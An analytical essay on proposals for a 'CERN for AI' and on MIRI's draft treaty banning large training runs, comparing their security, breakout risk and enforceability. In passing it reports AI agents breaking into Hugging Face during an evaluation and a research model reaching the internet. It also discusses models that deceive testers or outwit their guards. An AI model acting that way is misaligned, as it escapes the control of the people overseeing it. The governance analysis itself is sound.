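The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". The label refers to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share instruments few of them could afford alone. People apply it to a publicly funded alternative to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a plan for European computing power, and a joint project that builds frontier models. The safety institute would come closest to only studying models, but it would examine models that other organisations had trained and could deploy.

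Darryl Wright, who reviewed such proposals for a course on AI governance, found it unclear whether they aimed to make AI safer or more capable. He warned that the comparison could make people think they already know how to build such an organisation.

CERN's founding convention rules out work for military needs and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. These terms would be a reasonable start for a study-only charter. But CERN never needed other countries to hold back, because discoveries like the Higgs boson have no commercial or military use. Its success is therefore weak evidence that an institution can study frontier models while rivals profit from theirs.

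CERN also builds AI models to use them. In October 2026 it agreed to develop one called Flare with the French company Mistral, according to Marchandon's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The partners will train Flare on billions of simulated particle collisions, and it should replace some of the algorithms that now identify particles. A non-deployment agreement would probably permit Flare because it is a narrow scientific model.

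### A legal monopoly: MAGIC

Under the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, member countries would make it illegal for anyone else to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. They would order cloud companies to block larger runs, check that other members did the same, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. They would lower the threshold over time, because better algorithms get the same ability from less computation. The initial limit, which is the same as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would now stop every leading company from training new frontier models. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, could continue.

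MAGIC's computers would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, pass strict background checks and sign non-disclosure agreements that courts could enforce with prison sentences. After leaving, they could not join similar projects. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the facility in a neutral country such as Singapore.

The work would proceed in stages.

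1. Researchers experiment with the largest existing models and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe.
2. If they succeed, they slowly make the models more capable. If they can't prove a model safe, they stop and wait for new evidence.
3. The first products are scientific results from narrow systems, for instance in medicine, and every member receives them.
4. If MAGIC's systems seem safe enough, research moves on to powerful general-purpose AI, which member states might then deploy, sharing the profits.

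Nobody has proved that a large general-purpose model is safe, so if MAGIC kept to a standard of proof, it might only study such models for decades. But the paper sets a looser standard for moving on to general-purpose systems, requiring only that MAGIC's systems be "deemed to be sufficiently safe". *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti also co-wrote, would let world leaders and AI experts decide when innovation was safe and beneficial. Voters and companies would press those leaders to say yes.

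Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside whether states would accept the plan. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy, the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Countries whose companies already have frontier models would be in the position the United States was in then, and other countries would probably ask them to hand over the weights first.

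### A lead in place of a ban: Brundage's plan

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, describes a civilian project that a growing coalition of companies and countries would join. The coalition would first design secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, then build AI far beyond human ability, and finally distribute smaller distilled versions around the world.

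Security comes first because thieves would probably steal the capabilities of a poorly guarded project. Brundage wants the highest of the five levels of security for model weights defined by RAND, an American research organisation. He writes that the largest data centres are insecure and the secure ones are small. Success would mean that nobody could remove the weights without "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved".

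In Brundage's preferred version, the project would restrain rivals by getting far ahead of them. It could then take its time over safety, and a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety entirely. To get that far ahead, the project would have to bring in most of the leading companies, because they are now only months apart. A company that stayed out could keep selling its models in the meantime.

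A non-deployment agreement would forbid Brundage's last step, the release of distilled models. But his work on chips and data centres would still be useful, because a study-only institution would have to guard its weights at least as well as the one he proposes.

### Europe's blueprint and Europe's laboratory

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a detailed plan published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution that would compete with the American companies. Its members would be the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The institution would research interpretability and reliability, turn promising methods into large general-purpose models, build applications and develop hardware. In-house teams would handle sensitive work,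 and outside groups would do much of the rest.

The blueprint estimates that the institution would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Governments and companies would pay most of it, and the institution would also earn money by licensing its technology and renting out computing power. An independent board would advise on scaling up and deploying models, but the member states would have the final say. The plan requires the institution to improve Europe's competitiveness from its first day. In another article, the Centre for Future Generations claims that such an institute could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros. The interpretability research might produce the knowledge Olah hoped for, but the institution would need to deploy its models to meet its other aims.

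The project Europe has actually started is much smaller. France, Germany and the European Commission planned a non-profit laboratory, the Frontier AI Initiative, for the first quarter of 2026. In February its backers had not yet settled its funding, location or leadership, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026). On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI is probably the same project under a new name, since both are non-profit laboratories backed by the Commission that plan research on models of the physical world and expect to create companies.

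Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that EFAI's first phase should draw on more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners have pledged €800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The states are considering adding 100 million hours of AI chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running non-stop. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, 100 million hours on similar chips could yield about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. EFAI could then train a model far above MAGIC's limit, but only if the states let it use most of the chips together.

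EFAI plans to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. Its founders want open science as well as new companies, but they have not set rules for publishing models or weights. They have not presented EFAI as a way to restrain anyone. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) describes the seven-state project as a way to foster start-ups, and reports that President Macron told the same summit that Europe could win the AI race.

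In June, through a separate EU competition, the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build a model with more than 400 billion weights and make it openly available, according to Pala (2026) in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*. Once the model is released, nobody will be able to limit it to study.

### Smaller proposals and a comparison

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued for a Multilateral AI Research Institute in a white paper on international research cooperation. Sharing research this way does not require anyone to stop deploying models. No such institute seems to exist as of late 2026.

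Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, wants a facility on the scale of CERN's collider so that scientists can study AI properly. He argues that budgets of $10–100 million for shared university centres are at least 100 times too small, which implies spending at least $1–10 billion. The *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposal describes a lab with an endowment of more than $15 billion that would earn money by licensing its technology.

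The table compares the main plans. "European blueprint" is the Centre for Future Generations' proposal.

| | MAGIC | Brundage's plan | European blueprint | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs, perhaps led by the US and China | A growing coalition of companies and countries | EU and EEA states and trusted partners | Seven EU states, open to others |
| Ban on outside development | Yes, above 10^24 FLOP | No, it relies on a lead | No | No |
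| What it trains | Safer versions of existing models, narrow scientific models, then perhaps general ones | General models well beyond human ability | Trustworthy general-purpose models | Probably models of the physical world and tools for science |
| Who holds the weights | The consortium, on isolated computers | The project, in highly secure data centres | The institution, under its member states | Undecided |
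| What leaves the building | Vetted scientific results first | Distilled models | Licensed technology and applications | Open research, with rules for weights undecided |
| Later deployment | Possible, if the systems seem safe | Planned | Planned | Planned, partly through start-ups |
| Cost | No estimate | Data centres like those that now cost tens of billions of dollars | €30–35 billion over three years | Over €1 billion in the first phase |

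### Would any of them only study models?

None of the four proposed institutions would keep its models out of use permanently. MAGIC comes closest, because it would ban rival development and its general-purpose models might never be released if researchers could not make them safe. A permanently study-only institution would look like MAGIC without the final release stage.

Removing that stage would also remove much of the reason to join, because Hausenloy and colleagues expect countries to join partly for a share of the economic gains. A study-only institution could offer only its findings, useful results from narrow models and protection from other countries' AI. That might be enough for a country with no frontier companies, which would give up little by joining. The United States would give up tens of billions of dollars a year, so it would have to value the protection very highly.

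The other three plans would not restrain rivals. If the seven EFAI states decided never to deploy their models, the laboratory could survive on public money, but American and Chinese companies could carry on as before.

### Designing an institution that only studies

Nobody seems to have published a full design for a permanently study-only institution, but the proposals above contain many of the parts.

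Its charter would have to bar every use other than study, including unpaid use. The charter could list what staff may do with a model, such as testing it, altering it and examining its internals, and forbid everything else. Without such a list, the institution might let a member's finance ministry ask the model for advice, or use the model to write the institution's own software. The charter should not allow deployment once a model is safe, because staff who hoped to see it used would then have a reason to find it safe. Members could require unanimity and a wait of several years before changing the charter.

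The institution's income should not depend on its models. Licensing them would give it a reason to stretch the meaning of "study", as selling whale meat did for Japan's research whaling programme. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* supports the non-profit form because it shields researchers from the pressure to "release or perish". By the blueprint's estimate, members would have to contribute about €10–12 billion a year, roughly two to three months of Anthropic's reported revenue. Large states could afford this, but their parliaments would have to approve the money every year for an institution that sells nothing.

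Members should hold the weights jointly. The institution could encrypt them and divide the key so that, for example, any five of seven members can unlock a model together, and four or fewer learn nothing from their shares. No single government could then take the weights or block research. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the country that hosts the data centre could get them by seizing a running machine. Secure chips would make that harder, and so would choosing a host with no frontier AI industry.

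A joint institution would also have to decide what to publish. Without a deadline, vetting of the kind proposed for MAGIC could delay an awkward finding indefinitely. The charter could require publication after, say, 60 days unless most members object. If companies outside the institution kept developing models, late findings might describe faults that newer models no longer have.

Every member should receive the findings on the same day. Even then, a country with many chips and engineers could do far more with a better training method than one with neither. So the institution could release such methods only when all members agree, and share medical and scientific results freely. Members could pay according to national income, as CERN's do, without getting earlier access in return.

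An exit rule matters more for AI than it did for whaling. A state that left the institution would take no weights, key or refund, and its citizens on the staff would lose access the day it gave notice, though they would remember what they had learned. The state would then need months to gather chips and train its own model. Joint custody therefore avoids the very short breakout time that results when each party keeps its own models, but only if members also stop training frontier models at home.

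### Would an inspection agency be better?

In 2026 some advocates of binding limits argued that a CERN for AI is a distraction. They thought the politically realistic version was a new laboratory that would stay two or three generations behind the leaders and do little for safety. They also argued that a joint safety research centre would have no power over companies. They accepted that merging the leading companies into one project while everyone else paused would help, but did not expect the companies to agree.

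These critics think safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research will not fix. They want states to agree now on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. Altman and Hassabis have also called for a body modelled on the IAEA.

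In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Kevin Frazier argues for putting joint research first. Historical precedent doesn't show whether the institution or the agreement should come first. The IAEA began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, although the critics cite nuclear weapons as a case where the agreement came before the institution.

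Events in Europe support the critics so far. Seven governments pooled resources for a new laboratory in 2026 without limiting what anyone may deploy. Governments can give AI only limited attention, and it is easier to win support for a laboratory that promises jobs and national pride than for inspectors.

An agency alone would not solve the study-only developer's problem, because its inspectors would struggle to tell study from use. In a joint laboratory, scientists from rival countries would work on the same model and see each other's experiments, so members would find it much harder to use the model in secret. The agency would then have the easier job of checking that nobody trained frontier models elsewhere.

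The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a design in which only countries that accepted verifiable rules on computing could import large numbers of AI chips, and a single facility would do all frontier training. The facility would share its models under an agency's supervision. A study-only version would share the findings but keep the models inside the facility.

### Power, slower science and leaks

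A monopoly on the strongest models would give the people who control it enormous power. Brundage worries that somebody could take over such a project illicitly "and thereby possibly even the world". (Some people also object that an institution exempt from a ban is as dangerous as any other developer, which is an argument for banning training everywhere.)

A study-only charter would help, because the institution would have no armed forces or customers depending on its models. But a director could still ask a model for advice in private. Brundage suggests making clear who may know about a model's behaviour and who may change it, and protecting whistleblowers well enough that staff would quickly expose a false claim by their leaders. Joint custody of the key would add a check that no AI company has today, but it would do little good if the members conspired or if one was strong enough to bully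 the rest.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that putting safety research in one place could slow it down, because a variety of groups and methods would probably make faster progress. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although every extra site makes security harder. Slower research matters less if nobody outside is racing the institution. Outside researchers could also keep studying models that are already public and test whether the institution's methods work on them.

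While working on the Manhattan Project, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, whose scientists tested a close copy in 1949. This makes the project a poor example for Hausenloy and colleagues, who cite it, with its peak workforce of about 130,000, as proof that a large organisation can keep secrets.

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 5% with 50 people, 39% with 500, and over 99% with 5,000 (1 − 0.999^5000). Brundage therefore suggests trying out compartments, so that nobody knows every part of how the project builds its models. But he fears that too much secrecy would make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Compartments would also hinder interpretability research, because people who study a model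 need to know how their colleagues trained it.

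## If states could agree not to deploy, why not ban training as well?

A critic could say that the study-only strategy is either hopeless or unnecessary. Without an agreement, a study-only developer will probably fall behind rivals that deploy their models. To enforce an agreement, governments would have to count the world's AI chips, put inspectors in data centres and find penalties that a great power takes seriously. If they could do all that, they could also ban large training runs. A training ban would be easier to check than a non-deployment agreement, and nobody would hold dangerous new weights.

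The costs to industry make the objection stronger. Under either agreement, companies could keep selling their existing models but not new ones, so a non-deployment agreement would cost them almost as much as a training ban. Companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading model because they expect to sell it. If they couldn't, most would presumably stop training, and governments would have to pay for any training that continued. In practice, it might continue only in a few public laboratories.

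The fullest account of the alternative is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It does not address study-only strategies, but much of its reasoning applies to them.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid and allow

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body would run the agreement day to day, and any council member could veto its decisions. The agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training that would take, so the draft uses computation as a rough proxy for capability.

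| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP (about a week on 16 H100 chips) | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

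The lower limit for existing models exists because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so nobody could stop people from running them, but governments could stop large modifications.

Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict research, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years into the ban would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that avoid monitored sites, and on better AI chips. A division of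 the technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. People could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as medical diagnosis or robotics.

Within 120 days, states would have to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared sites. Countries outside the coalition would normally be unable to buy AI chips, which gives them a reason to join. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb a project heading for superintelligence, and the others would agree not to retaliate.

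The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence.
- Governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored AI development project exists and proceeds cautiously.

They think this could take decades. They concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and imposing costs on financial markets. They also say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign.

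### Why stop before dangerous models exist?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer could therefore create a dangerous model by accident, even if it planned only to study the model.

Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. The same would apply to a model that could automate much of AI research, because it might find more efficient methods that offset the limits on chips. Waiting would also give chips time to spread and states time to build secret data centres. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions the milder option of preserving the ability to shut down AI research later. It advises against this, arguing that the situation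 is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

OpenAI's accidents in 2026 support part of this argument. Its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the model that reached the internet in September was a research model. A non-deployment agreement would have allowed the work that led to both accidents, but a training ban signed early enough might have prevented them.

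But events have also weakened one of the draft's assumptions. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development. If governments banned training now and left existing models in use, they would have to stop people from using them for forbidden research. The training ban would then include a small non-deployment agreement, and inspectors would again have to work out what people were using models for.

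The ban would still be easier to check, because inspectors would look for one kind of forbidden use and the models would not improve much from year to year. The rough estimate that OpenAI's agents speed up its research by a factor of 1.2 also suggests the problem was manageable in late 2026. It will get harder to manage with each generation of models that companies release before states sign an agreement.

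### Is an exempt institution any safer?

MAGIC, the proposed consortium with a legal monopoly on advanced AI, would be allowed to train models that are forbidden to everyone else. A comment on *International treaty for global compute caps*, a post presenting the treaty drafted by Miotti, objected to this. The cap is proposed because nobody knows how to build human-level AI safely, so the commenter thought it made no difference who built it. If the cap is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, but if it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, it might be dangerous for MAGIC too.

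The commenter also thought the public could accept a limit with no exceptions but would not accept one that a supposedly more responsible group could ignore. Miotti co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, but his treaty does not mention the exemption.

Most training runs probably fall somewhere between safe and unsafe, but the argument treats each one as one or the other. Suppose each run above the cap has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If one institution does one run a year for ten years, the total risk is about 10%. If six developers each do the same, it is about 45%. A single institution is much safer than a race among six developers, but a ban that people obey avoids the risk altogether.

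An institution might also make each run safer than a company would. If it cut the risk per run to 0.1%, the ten-year total would be about 1%. The commenter's argument implies that it could not, because the danger comes from gaps in knowledge that careful people share. The six-developer figure may also be too high, because it assumes that the risks are independent. If all six used similar methods with the same hidden flaw, the first few runs would carry most of the risk, and limiting training to one institution would help less.

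How much isolation helps probably depends on how capable the model is. Researchers could keep a model slightly more capable than today's on disconnected computers and never give it tools, which would remove most of the ways it could do harm. Nobody knows whether this would work for a model that could outwit the people guarding it. The commenter's objection is therefore strong against an institution that builds superintelligence, but weaker against one that increases capability in small steps and inspects each model before training the next.

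Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could also permit exceptions for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology. The United States and China could each veto any exemption, whereas MAGIC would have a standing right to train.

### Does understanding powerful models require having them?

If researchers need powerful models in order to understand them, a training ban would stop the research that might make AI safe. Some faults, such as deceiving testers, may appear only in more capable models because they require abilities that weaker models lack. Olah also conjectures that models become alien once they pass human ability. Methods that work on today's models might therefore fail on later ones, and nobody would find out until the ban ended.

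Some people also want better models to help with the safety research. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, arguing that the first systems with human-level ability might not solve the alignment problem quickly and might not be trustworthy or controllable.

A simpler answer is that researchers are far from understanding the models they already have. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using the 50 to 100 large models that existed by mid-2025, and presumably any that developers trained before the agreement took effect. A study-only institute could work on these for years. It could deliberately give a model a fault to test whether its tools detected the fault, as long as the extra training stayed below 10^23 FLOP. But if it found a way to make general-purpose models much cheaper to train, that could count as banned research, which it could not publish.

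Researchers would need new models once they could explain the existing ones well and wanted to test their explanations on something more capable. Interpretability is nowhere near that point, so in its first few years, a training ban would probably do little to limit what they learn. It would limit them more if the most informative faults appear only in models slightly more capable than today's, and nobody knows whether they do.

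### Slowing down instead of stopping

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its *AI 2027* scenario, proposed a middle course called Plan A in July 2026. It would slow research and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe roughly a decade of slower, open development that would give people time to solve alignment. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, see all the research and agree on which parts to stop.

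Plan A does not require anyone to keep finished models out of use, so it is not a study-only strategy. But like a non-deployment agreement, it assumes that states can learn safely from models more capable than today's. One commenter on *AI 2040*, the plan's announcement, wanted the opposite policy on openness, under which only vetted people would learn how to build advanced AI and spreading the knowledge would be a serious crime. The commenter thought most of the benefit of such rules would come from slowing research.

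Another commenter wrote that Plan A predicts a treaty to slow AI development will eventually fall apart. If that is right, how long a ban has to last matters a great deal. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 77% chance of lasting five years but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. If the yearly risk were 1%, its chance of lasting 30 years would be about 74%. Anyone who expects alignment to take decades therefore needs an unusually durable treaty, and anyone who doubts that such a treaty is possible has a reason to do as much research as they safely can while a weaker one lasts.

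But the possibility of collapse also counts against a non-deployment agreement. If a training ban collapsed after ten years, developers would restart from roughly where they had stopped. If a non-deployment agreement collapsed then, each party could deploy ten years of improvements almost at once, in a world that had never used any of those models. This would be less dangerous if research had made the models safe by then. Otherwise, the training that the agreement allowed would have made the collapse much worse.

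### How would a training ban end?

If a ban also stopped research, scientists could not learn enough to agree that it was safe to lift. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a version of that prohibition.

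The MIRI draft allows researchers to use existing models, do monitored training runs below 10^24 FLOP, and possibly get exemptions for larger runs. They could therefore meet the condition of building up a record of solving alignment problems. But that record would come from weaker systems, and researchers could not be sure that the same methods would work on superintelligence.

The globally monitored project, one of the conditions for lifting the limits, could help close this gap. It resembles MAGIC but would start only after years of research. In the draft's illustrative stages, states first build trust by sharing information, then adopt the limits, then work on alignment and problems such as unemployment, and finally develop superintelligence safely. MIRI and the supporters of a joint institution therefore disagree more about when it should begin training large models than about whether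 to have one.

A study-only institution would differ from MIRI's plan mainly at the end, because it would never deploy its models. It could do the research in the meantime. If it used only existing models, it would be compatible with a training ban and would not need the exemption that MAGIC's critic objected to.

### Would shared knowledge keep states in?

Supporters of continued training can also argue that its findings would give states a reason to stay in the agreement. The MIRI draft relies mainly on what a state would lose by leaving, above all its AI chips. An institution that trained new models could also offer new medical and scientific results, which a state would stop receiving if it left.

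However, a state that left the agreement would keep the findings it already had, so past results would give it no reason to stay. The findings governments wanted most would often be ways to make AI more capable, which are also the most dangerous to share. Shared knowledge would therefore probably give countries with no frontier developers more reason to stay than it would give the United States.

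### Comparing the three regimes

| | Training ban | One exempt institution | Many parties train, none deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger during training | Low, if 10^24 FLOP is a safe limit | One developer's accidents | Accidents at every developer |
| Theft | Only models that already exist | One heavily guarded set of new weights | New weights in several countries |
| Breakout time | Weeks or months, because a cheat has to train a model | Months for a state that leaves, but almost none for anyone who seizes the site | Hours |
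| Knowledge gained | What existing and smaller models can teach | New models, studied by one group of researchers | New models, studied by competing groups |
| Ease of checking | Easiest, though inspectors also have to look for banned research | Similar outside the institution, and members watch each other inside it | Hardest, because inspectors have to judge why people run a model |

The difference in breakout time is large even if states hide few chips. For example, if a country with a million H100 chips hid 1.5% of them, or 15,000, those chips would need about 11 weeks to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but they could start running a finished model the same day.

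A training ban is the best choice if training itself can cause a disaster, or if nobody can tell in advance which run will produce a dangerous model. It also requires that researchers still have a lot to learn from existing models and that the treaty can last as long as the research takes. The case for a ban is weaker if existing models can already automate much of AI research, because governments would then have to police the use of those models anyway.

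One exempt institution is better if researchers soon learn all they can from existing models, and if careful, isolated work makes each training run much safer. States would also have to trust joint control of the weights. If one member could take over the institution, the world would have a single, very powerful developer and no rival to check it.

Letting many parties train is best only if several assumptions hold. Training and testing would have to be fairly safe, with most of the danger coming from deployment. Every laboratory would have to protect its weights from foreign spies, and inspectors would have to detect small-scale use. Competing groups would also have to learn much more than one joint institution could.

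Governments might still choose to ban deployment but not training, because they would give up the least that way. The United States could keep its lead in training, and every party would have a finished model ready in case another cheated. That may be the most likely reason for states to sign such an agreement before a training ban, but it has nothing to do with studying the models. A government that trained models mainly as insurance would want them ready to use at short notice, and its rivals would have good reason to fear that it would use them.
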